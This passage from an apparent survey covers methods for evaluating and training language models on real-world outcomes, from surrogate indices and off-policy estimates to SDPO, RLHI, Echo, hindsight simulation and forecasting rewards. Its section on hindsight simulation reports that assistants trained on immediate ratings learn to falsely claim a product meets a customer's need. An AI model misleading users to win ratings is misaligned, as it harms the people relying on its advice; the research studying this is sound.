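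Trying every action equally often can also produce poor estimates. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulation in which the new policy used only the ten most promising actions. When the old policy had spread 1,000 trials evenly over all the actions, the estimates were often close to zero or one because too few trials had involved those ten.

Open-ended text makes all of this harder. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so small differences multiply. If a new model gives each of 200 pieces of text a probability 2% higher than the old model did, the whole answer gets a weight of about 52. At 5% higher, the weight is about 17,000. Almost every long answer is also unique, so there are rarely identical cases to average over.

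One way round this is to ignore the wording and evaluate a few broader choices. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does this for an AI health coach, looking only at which tool it used and which style it wrote in. The researchers had to estimate the old probabilities and each user's chance of leaving a rating. They evaluated each turn of the conversation separately and made no claim about long-term results. The invoice assistant's answers could similarly be sorted into discounts, reminders and late fees. That would make the calculations manageable, but a polite reminder and a rude one would count as the same advice.

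Another approach is to train a simulator on the logs and run the new model in it, as in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026). This avoids the weights, but the estimate is only as accurate as the simulator's predictions of how people and software will respond.

### Using early signs in place of slow outcomes

Even a perfect randomised test has to wait for the outcome. If the developer wants to know whether a shop's customers are still paying on time a year later, it will probably have replaced the model before it finds out. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose predicting the slow outcome from early signs, known as surrogates. The method has three steps:

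1. Take older records that contain both the early signs and the eventual outcome, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from the signs. This prediction is the surrogate index, E[Y | S, X], where Y is the outcome, S is the early signs and X is what the developer knew about the user beforehand.
2. Run a randomised test for just long enough to see the early signs.
3. Predict the outcome for each user in the test, and compare the average prediction in the two groups.

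Suppose that in older records, 70% of shops whose next invoice was paid on time were still getting paid on time a year later, compared with 40% of other shops. If new advice raises the share of next invoices paid on time from 50% to 60%, the predicted one-year figure rises from 55% to 58%. The developer can therefore estimate within weeks that the long-term effect is three percentage points.

The calculation depends on two assumptions besides randomisation. The early signs have to capture the whole effect of the advice, so that shops with the same early signs can expect the same result whichever advice they got. The relationship between the signs and the outcome also has to be the same in the test as in the older records. Athey and colleagues show that the older records and the short test alone are not enough to check these assumptions.

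A stern letter could easily improve the early sign while making the eventual outcome worse, because the customer might pay the next invoice promptly and then move to another supplier. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait. Clicks on informative ads may predict purchases, but clickbait gets clicks from people with no interest in buying. They suggest combining several signs, such as clicks and time spent on the seller's website. This will probably reduce the error but not remove it.

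*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) examines another problem, hidden common causes. An organised owner may be more likely both to copy the assistant's draft email and to get paid. Copying then predicts payment in the old records even if the email has no effect, so advice that only gets more people to copy the draft will appear to work.

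The method has had some successes. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters using records from three other sites. The predictions were close to the actual effects. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that, after the first month, estimates based on a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue.

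Online platforms also find that early results usually lead to the same decision as later ones. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that the benefit of running more, shorter tests probably outweighs the loss of reliability.

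These results may not carry over to advice. Two months is a short time, and a platform's early measure is often a smaller sample of the long-term outcome, such as how much people watch. With advice, the early measure can be a different kind of event from the outcome, as when a user copies an email in order to get paid. The workshop participants also knew of cases where a short-term effect later reversed. When Facebook removed some of the quality checks from its ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbots may present a problem similar to the one they study, and conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

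Errors in the index can also be hard to notice. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, applied the index to an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The estimated effect was off by 24.9%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value only 7.2% of the time. A statistical check for the problem raised a warning in 11% of trials. The check detected the problem in a second experiment with 14 million users, so a large developer would have a better chance of noticing it.

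Chen recommends a method that combines predictions with whatever real outcomes have already arrived:

estimated effect = real effect among users with known outcomes + λ × (predicted effect among all users − predicted effect among users with known outcomes)

The number λ controls how much the predictions count. Suppose the real effect among users with known outcomes is two points, but the index predicts three for the same users and four for everyone. With λ = 1, the estimate is 2 + (4 − 3), or three points. If the index is always one point too high, the subtraction cancels the error. However, the users with known outcomes must be a random sample, so the developer would need to do a follow-up survey of randomly chosen users rather than rely on those who choose to report back.

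Combining predictions with a few real results can also help compare language models. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting some real results for each model rather than assuming that a scoring system works equally well for all of them. If flattering answers score too high, the more flattering model can rank higher even when its advice is worse.

### When one user's advice affects another's result

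A simple randomised test assumes that the advice one person gets doesn't change anybody else's result. Invoice advice may well break this assumption. If the assistant suggests the same reminder to every shop, a customer with ten suppliers will get ten nearly identical emails and may start to ignore them, even though the first one worked.

Discounts can distort a test in a different way, because a customer who cannot afford to pay everyone may first pay the shops that offer one. Suppose half the shops in a test offer a discount, and their on-time payment rate rises from 50% to 55% while the rate for the other shops falls to 45%. The test shows a gain of ten percentage points, but if every shop offered the discount, the rate might return to 50%.

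Rawat describes a case of this kind at Alibaba, which used reinforcement learning to bid for advertising space. In a test with ten advertisers not competing for the same keywords, the system increased purchases per unit of cost by 35%. With a thousand competing advertisers, the gain was 6%. A version that also rewarded each bidding agent for the results of all the advertisers raised the gain to 13%. The tests differed in other ways too, but competition is the most likely reason for most of the drop.

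If customers mostly buy from local shops, the developer can randomise whole towns instead of individual shops, so that competitors get the same advice. This leaves far fewer independent units to compare, so the results are less precise. Some interactions are too complex even for this approach. Bottou and colleagues thought it was probably impossible to control for both the users and the advertisers in an ad auction at the same time.

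Companies can also alternate the whole market between two versions, which is called a switchback experiment. For two weeks in five cities, the ride-hailing company DiDi switched every three hours between its old and new systems for matching drivers to passengers. Most rides finish within one of those periods. But a customer can take five weeks to pay an invoice, and the assistant would have switched many times by then, so each period would have to last months.

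The two groups can also affect each other through the model. If the developer keeps retraining both versions on everyone's conversations, what one version learns from its users will reach the other, and the difference between them will shrink. The developer can keep the data separate, but Sigerson and colleagues note that the system in the test may then behave differently from the one the company eventually launches.

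### What companies do in practice

One chapter of Rawat's survey covers reinforcement learning in recommendations, advertising, pricing, stock deliveries and other commercial uses. Few of the papers that call their results "real-world" meet his standard for a production deployment, since many report only a simulation or a test on historical data. Those papers report improvements from tens of percent to more than 100%. When companies compared a new system with the existing one in live use, the gains were typically about one or two percent.

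Part of the gap arises because live systems compete with methods that companies have spent years improving, but offline estimates can also be wrong. Rawat simulated a shop choosing between six discount policies and tried to rank them from old logs. One standard method produced a ranking that had almost no correlation with the true one (−0.04), even though the logs came from a policy that chose discounts completely at random. The random discounts had led customers to expect discounts, so the logs contained little about how customers behave under the best policy, which usually charged full price. When the logs came from seven different past policies, the correlation rose to 0.70.

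Inverse propensity weights did no better with the random logs. Each simulated history contained 40 decisions, and the method multiplied the weights across those decisions, much as it does across the pieces of a long answer. For the best policy, 500 histories provided about as much usable information as one or two would.

Companies therefore test in stages. In a shadow test, the new system runs on live requests, but users see only the old system's answers. This can reveal crashes, slow responses and obviously bad advice, but it cannot measure consequences because nobody acts on the new answers. Companies then usually run a randomised test on a small share of users, or a switchback if users affect one another. Where neither is possible, they rely on weaker comparisons. The shopping site Tmall could not legally show customers different prices at the same time, so it compared products priced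 by the new system with similar products priced by staff.

Nearly all the confirmed deployments come from a few very large companies, and most involve a narrow decision with quick, measurable results. The only language model in Rawat's list of these deployments is InstructGPT. OpenAI trained it with RLHF before releasing it, and did not train it on what happened to the people who used it.

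## Turning later events into a training signal

Suppose a developer has established that its model's advice on late invoices caused more customers to pay on time. To train the model on this result, the developer has to convert it into a signal that specifies which of the model's probabilities to raise or lower, and by how much.

The simplest training signal is a reward of 1 if an answer worked and 0 if it didn't. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. This wastes a lot of information. If an answer contains a good suggestion, a bad one and a friendly greeting, a single reward raises or lowers the probability of all three together. The model can still learn which part mattered, because the good suggestion will turn up more often in successful answers, but this takes many examples.

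Researchers have tried to learn more from each example by training on the user's next message, which often points to the exact fault, or by having people judge an answer once they know what it led to. Users' next messages are plentiful but usually contain little information about consequences. The second method requires waiting for the consequences or simulating them.

### Learning from the next message

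Models are often good at correcting themselves after a complaint. If the shop owner says that a draft reminder is too casual, the assistant will usually write a more formal one. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues use this ability to train the model to write the better version the first time. Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), has five steps:

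1. The model reads the conversation so far, x, and writes an answer, y. The developer records the probability of each token in the answer. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.
2. The user replies with a message, o.
3. The developer shows the same model the conversation again, with o added as a future message that should guide the answer. The model does not write a new answer. The developer only calculates how probable each token of the old answer is now.
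4. The developer compares the two probabilities of each token to get its advantage.
5. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, using only the original conversation as input.

The advantage of token i is the logarithm of a ratio:

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) ÷ π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

It is zero if the user's message makes no difference to the token, and negative if the message makes the token less likely.

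In one of the paper's examples, a user tells the model to answer YES or NO to the question "Is water wet?" The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the calculation for the first three tokens might look like this:

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 |
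| comma | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |

Training would barely change the probability of "YES" but would make the comma much less likely. Because the probabilities of all next tokens add up to one, other continuations, including stopping after "YES", would become more likely. A single bad reward for the whole answer would also have lowered the probability of "YES", even though that part was fine.

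The name comes from distillation, which means training one model (the student) to reproduce the probabilities of another (the teacher). In SDPO, the teacher is the same model with the user's message added to its input. The developer can compare the probabilities that teacher and student give to every possible next token, or only to the token that appears in the answer. The second option takes less compute and gives the same update on average.

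Many follow-up messages are unrelated to the previous answer, and these usually have little effect on SDPO's training signal. When a user asked for an email and then asked for 27 × 4, the second request hardly changed the probabilities of the email's words, so the advantages were close to zero. When the user instead asked for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had strongly negative advantages. A change of subject sometimes produced slightly positive advantages, so the method can wrongly treat moving on as a sign of satisfaction.

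Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection from WildChat made up of conversations with signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. The conversations contained about 50,000 interactions, each consisting of a conversation so far, an answer and the user's next message. The results for two of the models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, were:

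| Test | Qwen3-4B before | After | Qwen3-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (maths and coding) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 |

The larger model improved on every test. The smaller one gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on maths and coding, the only decline of more than 0.1 points among the four models. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when the model is good at interpreting what the user's message implies about its answer.

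They also trained the 8B model on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations. The AlpacaEval gain was 1.4 points instead of 2.6, and the maths and coding score fell by 0.6 instead of rising. Most of a developer's logs will resemble this random sample, so it helps to select conversations that contain feedback.

Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the logs, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written, lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so copying those answers does not explain the gains. The self-feeding chatbot had also become worse when it imitated its own replies. SDPO was still limited by its use of other models' answers, because the logs did not include the probabilities that those models had assigned to them. Without these probabilities, the researchers could not reweight the data and had to accept a biased approximation.

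Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue theoretically that SDPO approximately maximises the user's hidden reward, meaning how good the answer really is for that user. If users choose their messages in a particular rational way and the model draws statistically optimal inferences from them, the average advantage of a whole answer equals this reward minus a correction term. But the correction term also depends on the answer, so an answer with a higher advantage does not necessarily have a higher reward. The argument helps explain the method's success, but the benchmark results are better evidence that it works.

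Those results mostly concern wording, format and other qualities that a user can judge immediately. SDPO could also use a message that arrives six weeks later. If the owner wrote that a customer had left after receiving the stern letter, the developer could add that message in step 3. But the training signal would then depend on what the model inferred about the letter's effect. If the model attributed the customer's departure to the letter, training would make stern letters less likely, even if the customer had left because it was going out of business.

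*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents, using the recorded result of an action in place of the user's message. A complaint such as "too long" more or less contains the correction, but the result of an action shows only what happened, so the teacher has to infer from the task and the result what the agent should have done instead.

### Why another team found the feedback noisy

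In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi reached a less encouraging conclusion using some of the same data. They labelled the user messages in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the latter collected from a site where people compare chatbots. More than half of the messages late in a conversation contained feedback on the previous answer, and most of that feedback was negative.

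The rare praise was a poor guide to quality. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and the researchers found that users often praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused. Training on praised answers could therefore make a model less safe.

They concentrated on complaints instead. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, rewrote 20,000 of the answers that users had complained about, taking each complaint into account. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the rewrites. As a control, they trained the same models on GPT-4o-mini's answers to the users' original requests, written without seeing the first answer or the complaint. With conversations from WildChat, the results were:

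| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint helped on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by researchers, but hurt on WildBench, whose questions are longer, harder and come from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. An owner who complains that a reminder is too long is talking about that reminder, but training on the complaint can teach the model to write short letters for everybody.

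The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they use different comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues compared each model with itself before training, and the rewrites in the table improved three of the four scores. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the complaints taught a small model anything it couldn't learn from GPT-4o-mini without them, which is a harder test to pass. The SDPO experiments have no equivalent control, such as replacing each user's message with a general instruction to be direct and follow the format, so such an instruction alone might have produced some of the gain.

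The training methods probably account for much of the remaining difference. Liu and colleagues' models learned to imitate every word of a new answer, so a misguided complaint could affect them as much as a sensible one. SDPO changes an answer only where the user's message changes the model's own predictions. The Qwen models were also newer and better at following instructions than Vicuna and Mistral, although this matters less for the rewrites because GPT-4o-mini interpreted the complaints.

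The papers' results also suggest that follow-up messages are better for teaching a model how people like their answers than how to solve difficult problems. The smaller Qwen model got worse at maths and coding, as did the larger one when it trained on random conversations, and the rewrites did worst on WildBench's harder questions. Because the papers use different models and benchmarks, a direct comparison would be needed to determine how much each explanation contributes.

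### Rewrites, lessons and finished work

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Meta called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), which adds two things to rewriting. First, it uses a preference between two answers. The model rewrites its answer in response to the user's complaint, and training makes the rewrite more likely relative to the original, instead of only imitating the rewrite. Second, the model is given a "persona" during training, which summarizes what the user has tended to want in past conversations. This makes the model less likely to learn one person's taste for short letters as a rule for everyone.

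For users who leave no feedback, a second version of RLHI generates 64 answers to each request. A reward model scores them, taking the user's persona into account, and training favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one.

RLHI could draw on a lot of data, because users retried a request and gave some feedback in 26.5% of the user messages in WildChat. Only 1.25% of the messages were praise. Jin and colleagues also found that data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount from ten users.

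Their controls support Liu and colleagues' caution about how much the complaints contribute. A judge model compared each system's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, and the Llama model won 32.5% of the time before this training. Training on rewrites made without the user's complaint raised this to 46.3%, and using the complaint raised it to 52.0%. So the complaints added about 6 of the 19.5 points gained, and the rest of the procedure added the others.

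A filter was even more important. It used a reward model to discard low-quality examples, including rewrites that scored worse than the original answer. In a separate comparison, RLHI gained 23.4 points with the filter and 2.5 without it. So complaints can be useful only if the developer already has a good way to recognise a better answer. A reward model that cannot predict which letters get invoices paid, for example, could easily discard the most valuable corrections to invoice advice.

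*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), by Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft, addresses a different problem, which is that one conversation may contain too little information to learn from. A model first reads a series of past attempts at a task and writes down general lessons. Training then teaches the model to act as it would with those lessons in its context, even when they aren't there. In effect, this moves the lessons into the weights, so that everyone who uses the model benefits from them. The improved model goes back into use, and the cycle repeats.

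The researchers tested this on two simple puzzle games whose rules the model had to discover. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, the model initially solved 7.5% of the puzzles. Training on raw records of past games raised this to 7.8%, while training on the extracted lessons raised it to 21.4%. In the other game, a small model learned more from lessons based on its own games than from a larger model's lessons, possibly because the larger model's strategies were too difficult for it.

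The feedback in these games described real results, such as reaching the goal or falling into a hole, and a player who falls into a hole knows immediately which move was to blame. The cause can be harder to identify in reports from shops. A model might write down "discounts make customers pay sooner" when they paid sooner because the holiday season had ended, and training would then spread the mistaken lesson to all users.

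*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent that learns from what people keep, and applies it to a tool that suggests code as programmers type. The system records the text before and after the cursor at the moment of each suggestion. When the programmer moves to another part of the file or changes the surrounding text, the system takes whatever code now fills the gap as the correct answer. A second model trims that code to the length of a reasonable suggestion, and a checking step removes code with errors or passwords. The developer then trains the tool to produce the trimmed code from the original context.

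This is much more useful than a complaint, because the finished code is a complete example of what the tool should have written. The data is also abundant. The tool's more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day. The main training set had 50,000 examples, fewer than 2% of one day's requests.

Over five months, as the team kept improving the process, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Acceptance can also rise if a tool offers only its safest suggestions, and Echo does train the model to make no suggestion at times. But the share of all code that came from the tool also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the model was probably better and not just more cautious. Among users outside the company, acceptance was 25.0% with the ordinary model and 37.6% with the one trained by Echo. This is the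 strongest evidence for any of the methods based on users' next steps, because it comes from a working product rather than a benchmark.

However, finished code shows only what a programmer settled for. The Echo paper warns that such code may be a temporary compromise, and it could still fail a week later. Echo also follows each piece of work for only minutes or hours. Over days or weeks, it becomes hard to tell which suggestion contributed to the final version, a problem the paper leaves for future work. A similar system could learn from the final version of the reminder email that a shop owner sends, but not from whether the customer pays.

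### Judging an answer once its results are known

A user's immediate reaction to advice depends partly on how they expect it to turn out, and the assistant's answer can influence that expectation. Training on the reaction therefore rewards the assistant for raising the user's hopes, whether or not the advice justifies them.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing an answer. Let U be the user's utility, meaning how good the eventual consequences are for that user. Then:

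foresight value = the average U that the user expects, given what they believe after the conversation

hindsight value = the average U that follows from the actual state of the world, or from a model of the world that the assistant's answer cannot influence

Their main example is a shopping assistant. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of those on sale has it. The utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the television they buy lacks the required feature. If it has the feature, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable model divided by the price the customer paid, so the maximum is 1.

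| Assistant's answer | What the customer expects | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| None of these has 8K | 0 | 0 |
| The cheapest one has 8K | 1 | −1 |

The false answer gets a rating one point higher than the true one if the customer rates the conversation before buying, but one point lower if the customer rates it after the television arrives. Training makes whichever answer gets the higher rating more likely, so training on the earlier ratings can lead the assistant to give the false answer even if it has no intent to deceive.

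Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) delays the rating until after the result, but simulates the result so that nobody has to wait. It works as follows:

1. The assistant talks to a simulated customer, a role played by a language model.
2. The simulated customer decides which product to buy, if any.
3. A world model, which is also a language model, reveals whether the product meets the customer's requirement.
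4. The simulated customer compares two such experiences and chooses the better one.
5. Training makes the assistant's preferred answers more likely, as in ordinary RLHF.

In the version that represents RLHF, the simulated customer chooses without step 3. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

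For one shopping assistant, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 but lowered average utility to −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings gave a satisfaction of only 0.41 but a utility of 0.18. The benefit did not require a very accurate simulator. Utility was still 0.12 when the assistant's own small model simulated the results. An inaccurate simulator makes mistakes, but the assistant cannot earn a better rating by giving the customer false expectations, because its words don't affect what the simulator shows.

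Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained models on 200 people recruited online. Half used a model trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products with some features hidden. They could ask the chatbot about the required feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, found out whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

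| Measure | RLHF (immediate feedback) | RLHS (hindsight) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The 0.05-point difference in first ratings could easily be due to chance. A developer who looked only at those ratings would have considered the two models equally good, although people who used the RLHF model did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. First ratings correlated significantly with how well people did for the RLHS model but not for the RLHF model, so immediate ratings may become more informative once an assistant stops misleading people.

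### What real outcomes would add and cost

All the outcomes in this research were simulated. The customers and products in training were imaginary. The people in the later study were real, but they had no money at stake and were buying to meet an assigned requirement. A "bad outcome" was a message that the television lacked the feature. The experiment is strong evidence that delayed ratings are better than immediate ones when the result is clear, but it doesn't show that a model can learn from the results of advice in people's lives.

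The television is also an easy case for a simulator because its features are listed, while the ways customers might react to a stern letter are not. A simulator might predict that the customer pays but miss that the customer moves to another supplier three months later. Training would then favour stern letters, however many simulations the developer ran. Real outcomes would include such surprises, and are probably most useful for showing what the simulator leaves out.

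Real outcomes would take far longer to collect. A set of 10,000 comparisons involves 20,000 experiences, which would take 32 years to collect if 12 shop owners a week reported back on invoice advice. If all 1,200 who ask each week had connected their accounts, it would take about four months, plus the wait for the last invoices to fall due. Some owners would also lose money while the developer found out which advice was bad. Liang and colleagues cite the practical and ethical difficulty of exposing people to real consequences as a reason to simulate those consequences.

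A simulator also lets the developer compare what happens to the same customer after each of two answers, although both outcomes are only predictions. Waiting for real outcomes can't provide this comparison, because in reality the customer follows only one answer.

Even when ratings are based on real outcomes, how long the rater waits matters. Liang and colleagues prove that, if people value later consequences less than immediate ones, the maximum error from rating early shrinks steadily as the wait grows. If each week's consequences count 10% less than the previous week's, a rating after six weeks could be off by up to 48% of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice, and a rating after a year by less than half a percent.

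A sensible compromise would be to train mostly on simulated outcomes and use a random sample of real ones to check the simulator. If stern letters led to more lost customers among the real shops than in the simulation, the developer could correct the simulator before training on more of its predictions. Real outcomes can similarly be used to correct an estimate based on surrogates.

### Training on questions the world will settle

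Training on real later events is most advanced in forecasting. A model can predict whether a central bank will raise interest rates, and within weeks anyone can look up the answer. The developer does not need user reports or simulated results.

The usual reward is based on the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best average score by giving their honest probability. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.30.

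*FutureWorld* (2026), by Han, Zhang and colleagues, describes a complete loop of this kind. At 8 p.m. each day, the system gives a model questions that should have an answer by the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The model searches the web and gives a probability. The system stores everything the model did, looks up the results at 8:30 p.m. the next day, calculates the rewards and updates the model's weights. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds. A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

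The system drops questions if it can't find a reliable answer in time. This is convenient, but it favours events that websites report promptly. The one-day limit also excludes most consequences of advice.

Most researchers use questions that already have answers, which avoids the wait, but the model may know them in advance. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk by training GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025, on events after its release. They used 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket and let the model search only news articles published by the date of each forecast.

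The model forecast each event on several dates, and the eventual result determined the reward for every forecast. This turned the 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. The model learned more than it did from a single forecast per event, because it had to make predictions from both limited early evidence and fuller later evidence. But four forecasts of one election all depend on the same result, so the model learns less from them than from forecasts of four different elections.

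On events from March to May 2026, the trained model did considerably better on two benchmarks:

| Benchmark and measure | Equal odds for every option | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-Dojo, accuracy | 22.9% | 41.6% | 50.5% |
| Forecast-Dojo, Brier score | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| FutureX, accuracy | 30.6% | 51.3% | 57.9% |
| FutureX, Brier score | 0.680 | 0.612 | 0.528 |

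These Brier scores are higher than 0.25 because many questions have several possible answers and the score adds up the errors for all of them. Before training, the model often picked the right answer, but its probabilities on Forecast-Dojo were only slightly better than giving every option equal odds. Further tests indicated that during training it had learned both to find better evidence and to use it better.

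A small choice in the training method can undo the benefits of a proper scoring rule. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model make several forecasts of the same event and compares each score with the group's average. It then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model's forecasts cluster around 80%. Their Brier scores vary about four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives the cases where the event doesn't happen a quarter of their proper weight, and training pulls the forecasts towards 94%. Ye and colleagues left out the division. When they put it back, the probabilities got worse but the share of correct top choices hardly changed, so a developer who measured only accuracy might not have noticed the problem.

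Training on the Brier score can also lead a model to avoid committing to an answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model mainly on about 50,000 questions drawn from news articles, where the model had to name the answer itself. When the model's confidence was low, the Brier score rewarded a correct guess little more than a wrong one. Adding a separate reward for correct answers improved accuracy without worsening the Brier score, and the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time.

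Luck is a harder problem, because a reward based on one event can reinforce bad reasoning that happened to produce the right forecast. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that such a reward can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises the outcome. Over thousands of events, luck mostly cancels out, and the skill the model learns seems to carry over to new questions. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports better accuracy and calibration on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, even compared with much larger models.

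Forecasts avoid the attribution problem because the model usually has no effect on the event. The temperature in Dallas, for example, doesn't depend on what the model predicted. But this also means the model learns only how the world behaves, which should help it give better advice, and not how its own outputs affect people.

A developer could have the assistant record a forecast with each piece of advice. For example, the assistant might privately estimate a 60% chance that a customer will pay the next invoice on time if the owner offers a discount, and accounting data could show a month later whether the customer did. Training on many such forecasts would improve the assistant's predictions of what happens after it recommends a discount. To learn whether the discount causes the payment, the developer would still have to vary the advice at random.

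### Which outcomes each method can use

| Method | Can use | Cannot use |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO | Anything a user writes about an answer, including a reported result | Silence, or a result that nobody describes |
| RLHI | Complaints that lead to a better answer, and past preferences | Corrections whose value the reward model cannot recognise |
| Online Experiential Learning | Written descriptions of results, combined across many attempts | Results missing from the record |
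| Echo | Work that the user finishes and keeps | Advice that leaves no finished text, and whether the work later succeeds |
| RLHS | Consequences that a simulator can predict | Consequences that the simulator leaves out |
| Training on resolved forecasts | Events with a clear answer and a known date | Results with no agreed answer, and the effect of the advice itself |

SDPO or RLHI can use the owner's complaint that a letter is too stern. If the owner rewrites the letter before sending it, a system like Echo can learn from the final version. A payment recorded in a connected account could show whether a forecast was right, or replace the simulated result in RLHS. But if the customer pays promptly and then stops ordering, there may be no complaint, edit or missed payment to learn from, and the system may miss the lost orders unless the developer decided in advance to track repeat orders.

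## Updating a model while people are using it

Most developers release a newly trained version of a model every few months. Some now do it every week, and the coding tool Cursor has done it several times a day. Faster releases bring improvements to users sooner, but they leave less time to check each version and too little time to observe outcomes that take longer to appear.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

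Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits the code. Cursor (2026) announced in August that it had become part of SpaceX. SpaceX has since renamed Cursor to Grok Build, according to Smith's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (2026).

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), describe how Cursor retrains Composer on its own use:

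1. Cursor serves the current version to programmers.
2. The tool records how they respond to Composer's work, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
3. Software turns the responses into rewards.
4. Training adjusts all the model's weights to raise the average reward.
5. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions, meaning things the model now does worse. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

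The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five versions a day. Composer also trains in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training on real use avoids the errors that come from simulating people.

Cursor first used this approach for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

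0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and benefited mainly from seeing fewer unwanted ones.

### Why the data must be fresh and plentiful

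Tab and Composer both learn by reinforcement learning, and the standard formula for the update is

∇J = average of r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

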